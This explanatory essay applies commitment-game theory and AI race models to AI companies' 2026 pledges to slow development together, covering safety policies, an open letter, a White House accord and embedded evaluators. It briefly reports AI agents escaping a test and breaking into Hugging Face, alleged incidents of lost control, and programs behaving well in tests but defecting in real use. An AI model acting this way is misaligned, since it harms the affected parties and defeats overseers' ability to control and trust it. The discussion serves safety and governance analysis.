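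In earlier work, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed that parties send representatives with altered goals. The others would then have to check how each representative makes decisions. In the seaway agreement, everyone can see afterwards whether the countries did what the papers and the lottery required, so a court or the threat of a bad reputation could enforce it. But the penalty for breaking the agreement would have to be more than 11, because if the lottery gives Bob −1, he could get 10 by claiming only the disputed part instead.

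Sauerberg and Oesterheld also ask how hard it is for a computer to find safe improvements in general:

| Kind of promise | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Not to use certain actions | Deciding whether any safe improvement exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly |
| To convert written choices into lotteries over real actions | A computer can decide quickly whether a safe improvement exists |
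| To convert each pair of written choices into a single real outcome | Fast for a fixed number of parties, and somewhat slower in general |
| One party acts on a fixed function of what it would have done by default | Finding a safe improvement is NP-hard, so at least as difficult as NP-complete problems |

If all the parties can prove what they would have done by default, they can agree to replace each wasteful outcome with a better one. A safe improvement then exists whenever the game could still end wastefully after they rule out moves that are always worse than some other move.

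These agreements don't end the commitment race, because each country still wants its own navy to go unopposed. The parties also have to choose among possible agreements. In the seaway dispute, other lotteries would add 2 to each of Ann's payoffs and leave Bob's unchanged, so Bob would have good reason to hold out for the version in the table.

### Revealing a secret on conditions

Parties may also fail to agree because they have private information. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) study devices that reveal a party's private information only if the other party's device meets certain conditions. One of their examples is a dispute over territory in which proving strength also exposes a weakness.

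Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war would cost each country 0.1. Bob would win with probability 0.7 if his army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so he will refuse any offer below 0.6 if it is strong and below 0.2 if it is weak. Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that it is strong. She gets 0.68 on average if she offers 0.2 and 0.40 if she offers 0.6, so she offers 0.2, and war follows if Bob's army is strong.

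Bob could admit inspectors to prove his strength, but they would also discover a weak point in his defences. If Ann then attacked it, he would lose 0.2 and end up with 0.4, less than the 0.6 he expects from war, so he keeps the inspectors out. Conditional devices let him admit them on the condition that Ann's device commits her to offer him 0.7 and leave the weak point alone. If Bob is strong, he then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and Ann gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 she would expect from fighting him.

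DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such devices. It covers any achievable outcome that each party, given what it privately knows, finds no worse than the punishment the others could impose. Parties that follow the plan reveal their private information to each other but not to a party that departs from it. Because a party can withhold evidence but can't fake it, the theorem can include outcomes in which a party would otherwise gain by misrepresenting what it knows. Theorems for devices that can't reveal information have to exclude those outcomes. DiGiovanni and Clifton also build programs that work this way for more than two parties, but they said the systems of 2022 weren't transparent enough to use them.

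### Whether the code can be trusted

Tennenholtz's programs run on a shared computer, which ensures that the code Bob shows is the code that runs. If each party uses its own computer, Bob could show Ann a peaceful program and run one that attacks. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each of two parties can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other but makes a different move, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. Open code then no longer helps them, and in the border game both attack.

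Even if only Bob can change his behaviour without being noticed, he will attack whatever Ann's program does, and she then does best to attack too. Ann could test Bob's program, but testing works only if the program can't tell a test from a real meeting. Otherwise, Bob could make it behave well in tests and attack at the border. Simulation has the same weakness and also requires Bob to give Ann a working copy of his program.

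A neural network's owner could disclose everything about it and still leave others unsure what it will do. Duclaux and colleagues study such partial knowledge with eight simple programs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each program receives only a probability for each opponent it might face, and it cooperates if the opponent is likely enough to be one it would cooperate with.

When programs required a probability of 80% and had information about how the opponent behaves, full cooperation became possible once that information removed 48% of their uncertainty. At 47%, every equilibrium was mutual defection. Programs that required only 50% could cooperate once the information removed 14% of their uncertainty, while programs that required certainty needed complete information. These thresholds depend on the eight programs and don't predict what would happen between large networks. But they suggest that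 programs may not need to read each other perfectly if they tolerate some risk.

In a larger group, members have to decide what to do about one whose code they can't read. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-party prisoner's dilemma that we can extend to seven. A party that cooperates gives 1 to everyone, including itself, while one that defects keeps 2. Each party gets 7 if all seven cooperate and 2 if all defect.

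Suppose one of seven parties has an unreadable program that defects. If the other six still cooperate, they get 6 each and the defector gets 8. But any of the six could then get 7 instead of 6 by doing the same. The group can prevent this by cooperating only if all seven programs are readable, so that a party that hides its code gets 2. But a party may fail to make its program readable despite trying. If this happens to each party 5% of the time, independently of the others, the agreement fails 30% of the time with seven parties and 75% of the time with 27. The group could tolerate one unreadable member, but this would give every member a reason to hide its code.

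## AI developers' pledges to slow down together

AI companies can't show one another anything as reliable as the source code that two programs can read to decide whether to cooperate with each other. In 2026, several of the companies' leaders argued that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. They made a series of promises, including some they could keep alone and others that needed rivals or governments to act too.

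### The promises of 2026

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pause unilaterally if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next risk level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, made restraint depend on competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Anthropic argued, in GovAI's summary, that if it slowed down and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead.

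*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by one of the people who pushed for the change, explains that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar promises. The writer concedes that outsiders could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. So the original promise had a published loophole. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. Schelling's board of directors, by contrast, made its mandate believable by being unable to meet for months, and so unable to change it.

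On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a future slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that they did not call for a slowdown now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that no single company could risk slowing down alone.

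According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote in early September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. By then, OpenAI had paused parts of its development after its agents escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This agreement would need government support. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

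Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed about pacing and promised to adopt the same kind of evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes, however, that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

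On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Each company chooses its own auditor, because the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

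A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but the channel does not commit either country to slow down.

| Pledge | First mover | Did it depend on others? | What outsiders can check | Cost of breaking it |
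|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February policy | Anthropic | Yes, on its lead over competitors | The text, but hardly how Anthropic judges its lead | Criticism, which a revision may soften |
| July letter | Employees of several companies | Yes, on an international effort | Who signed | None, since nobody promised to slow down |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | No | What the evaluators publish | The evaluators could report it |
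| Evaluators at OpenAI | Anthropic, with OpenAI following | Not formally, but Altman was answering Amodei | The terms of access and the reports | Criticism |
| White House accord | Six companies together | No | Whether each company has an auditor and a committee | No legal penalty |
| US–China channel | Two governments together | Yes | Very little | Less trust in the next crisis |

The accord didn't need a unanimous vote, so no company could hold it up by refusing to sign. An all-but-one rule stops a single committee member from blocking a deal, but it doesn't solve the companies' problem, because a developer that stays outside an agreement can keep racing. The last company to sign also doesn't have the same advantage as the last rebel group in a peace process, since a company that holds out may just want its rivals to slow down without it, rather than any concession.

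### What the evaluators can see

Companies have begun to carry out their promise of outside evaluators more clearly than their other pledges. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving access to its models to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The evaluators can publish without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI followed a month later with four organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

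| Evaluator and company | People or length | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions for customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models work covertly against their developers | OpenAI picks the staff they may talk to and can withhold some information |
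| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | A narrower assessment than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

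Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

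Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible assessors but thinks it fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord requires only some outside auditor, so OpenAI can plausibly claim to have met it while falling short of Altman's stronger pledge. Pressure may also have played a part, since California sued OpenAI that same week over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

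Anthropic's arrangement looks closer to what it promised, but Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has fully kept its promise, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

Limits on an assessment do less damage if the assessors can describe them. In the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, a right the paper treats as essential to the pilot. Readers would then know that information is missing, but not what it is.

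A company could also give outsiders access and still not give them a reliable picture. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had six days in total at OpenAI. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Assessors who want to stay also have some reason to avoid offending OpenAI, because it can decide whether to renew a pilot.

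### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with a payoff of 0. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e, called enmity, is how much a team minds losing to a rival.

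Suppose Ann's and Bob's teams know that Ann is ahead by a gap g. If she chooses safety s, Bob can overtake her only with safety below s − g, so overtaking is worth slightly less than s − g to him. Letting her win is worth s(1 − e). He will therefore cut his own safety to overtake her if

s − g > s(1 − e), or s > g/e.

In the safest equilibrium, Ann chooses a safety level of s = g/e, where g is her lead over Bob and e is the enmity between them, or full safety if g is larger than e. Bob chooses s − g, so Ann would lose if she were any more careful. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, she chooses 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If her lead shrinks to 0.1, the risk rises to 80%. Riskier equilibria also exist when e is below 1, because Bob may cut his safety further and force Ann to do the same.

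Now suppose neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and every capability between 0 and μ is equally likely. In a symmetric equilibrium, both choose the same s and each wins half the time. If Ann raises her safety by a tiny amount h, she gains h in the half of cases in which she wins. But her chance of winning falls by h/μ, and winning is worth es more to her than losing. The gain and loss balance when

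1/2 = es/μ, or s = μ/(2e).

With n teams, each wins 1/n of the time, so s = μ/(ne), again up to a maximum of 1. A team that knows only its own capability c chooses c/(1 + (n − 1)e). We can use these results to calculate the risk of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1, which means that a team finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
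|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, because each has less chance of winning and so loses less by cutting safety. Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. When enmity (e) is 0.5, the three risks for five teams fall to 20%, 44% and 45%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the risk. A team that doesn't know where it stands might still win, and would then benefit from having been careful. A team that knows it is behind has less reason to be careful, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. By these formulas, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but learning about rivals' capabilities doesn't always increase it. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 50% if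 they know nothing, 78% if each knows only its own capability, and 67% if both know everything and reach the safest equilibrium.

### What an agreement would change

If all five teams in the table agreed to full safety without knowing any team's capabilities, each would still win a fifth of the time, with no disasters. A team's expected payoff would rise from 0.08 to 0.20. This fits Amodei's claim that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work without sacrificing anyone's commercial advantage.

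But a team that secretly cut its safety to 0.7 would win 35% of the time and have an expected payoff of 0.245. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios described the companies' position. Inspectors who could exclude a cheating team from the race would need to catch it only a little over 18% of the time to remove the temptation, assuming that small breaches are as easy to catch as large ones. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can report a breach, but neither company's pledge gives them the power to exclude a cheating team.

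The temptation to cheat also depends on enmity (e), which is how much a company minds a rival's safe success. With five teams and μ = 2, full safety is an equilibrium without any agreement if e is 0.4 or less, so companies with this little enmity would have no reason to cheat.

### Where the race of 2026 differs

Several of the model's assumptions fit AI developers. The signers of the July letter described intense competitive pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone, and Anthropic gave the same reason for weakening its promise to pause. An accident at one company could also hurt everyone. Amodei urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own failure.

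The assumption of a single winner fits AI development less well. Companies keep releasing new models in turn, and a company that finishes second can still make money and try again. They also decide repeatedly how cautious to be, so they can respond to what others do. OpenAI paused some of its work without waiting for its competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no company can slow down alone, although a short pause sets a company back much less than a permanent one.

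In the model, caution only slows a team down. Amodei thinks it can also help a company compete, in what he calls a race to the top. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators is some evidence for this, though the narrower access it later gave suggests that imitation weakens when a practice becomes burdensome. Mowshowitz objects that a company has to build ever more powerful AI to lead this race, so it also speeds up the race to build powerful AI.

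Armstrong and colleagues also leave out governments, which forced delays in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. So a company deciding whether to slow down may also have to consider what officials will require of everyone.

The finding about information applies less directly to evaluators, because the danger in the model comes from knowing how capable the teams are, and evaluators mostly check how careful they are. An evaluator could confirm that a company kept its safety promises without revealing how far ahead the company was. Anthropic already treats details of its computing power and training as too commercially sensitive to publish. But outsiders can't check a promise about the pace of progress without knowing something about capabilities. OpenAI later published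 data on how its models' ability to predict text had changed over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. A rival could use the same data to judge how close it is to catching up.

### The case against slowing down together

Trump continues to support rapid AI development, and the White House prefers to make companies responsible for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms of the accord he signed with industry leaders as pressing ahead, showing optimism and leaving companies to police themselves. The signers agreed that every company is responsible for developing "its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. On this view, a company that finds a problem should fix it, and nobody else has to stop. That works for a fault that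 a company can find and contain by itself, but it doesn't answer the claim that competition leaves every company too little time to look for faults.

Musk's suggestion of withholding capabilities from the public would keep dangerous tools from some people who might misuse them, but it would do little about accidents inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before its release, and that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

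Others fear that China would overtake a slower America. Amodei shares this fear and uses it to argue against a complete pause, though not against slower progress. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to protect the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of models. This makes his third step harder, because the United States would be asking China to accept a slower race while trying to keep it behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that minds losing has the most reason to cut safety.

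A slowdown also delays AI's benefits, even if everyone takes part. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of one that became curable a few years later. He also thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the risks from models that weak. Someone who thinks the same of today's models would reject a joint slowdown even if everyone else kept to it.

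Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Reliable checks on compliance could resolve Amodei's objection if it is only that others might keep going, but they would make no difference if he thinks that the benefits of AI are too great to postpone or that companies can build it safely anyway.

In November, Amodei moved from promises toward law by proposing that Congress require risk assessments, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators. His proposal would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and pace frontier development, and he wants states to be able to pass stricter rules. A law would give companies more reason to keep their promises and would bind American companies that never made one. Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that assessments would restrain a company determined to satisfy only their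 wording.

### Checking an agreement between states

Evaluators can work inside Anthropic because the company invited them. A government has more reason to refuse foreign inspectors, who might learn military or commercial secrets. Amodei says any coordination with authoritarian governments must take seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how states could check rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. They describe six largely independent approaches:

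- One relies on security features built into the chips.
- Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips.
- Three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers.

They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that some of the technology did not yet exist or still needed testing against determined opponents. Approaches that rely on people need the least new technology, but they depend on staff being able to speak safely.

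Several weak checks can be strong in combination. If each of six independent checks had only a 30% chance of exposing a violation, at least one would expose it 88% of the time. A country that wanted to cheat would then have to defeat all six, or do without large numbers of chips and fall behind in the race. But the checks might share a weakness, for example if the inspected government supplied all the equipment and chose all the staff. A weakness that defeated all six could reduce the chance of detection to almost nothing. Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of evasion until researchers have tested the devices under realistic conditions.

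Even a reliable check would cover only what the states had agreed to measure. The number of chips or the computing power used in training can show how large a project is, but not how carefully its developers work. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to verify than a promise to make AI safe. However, better methods could still let developers make faster progress with the same number of chips.
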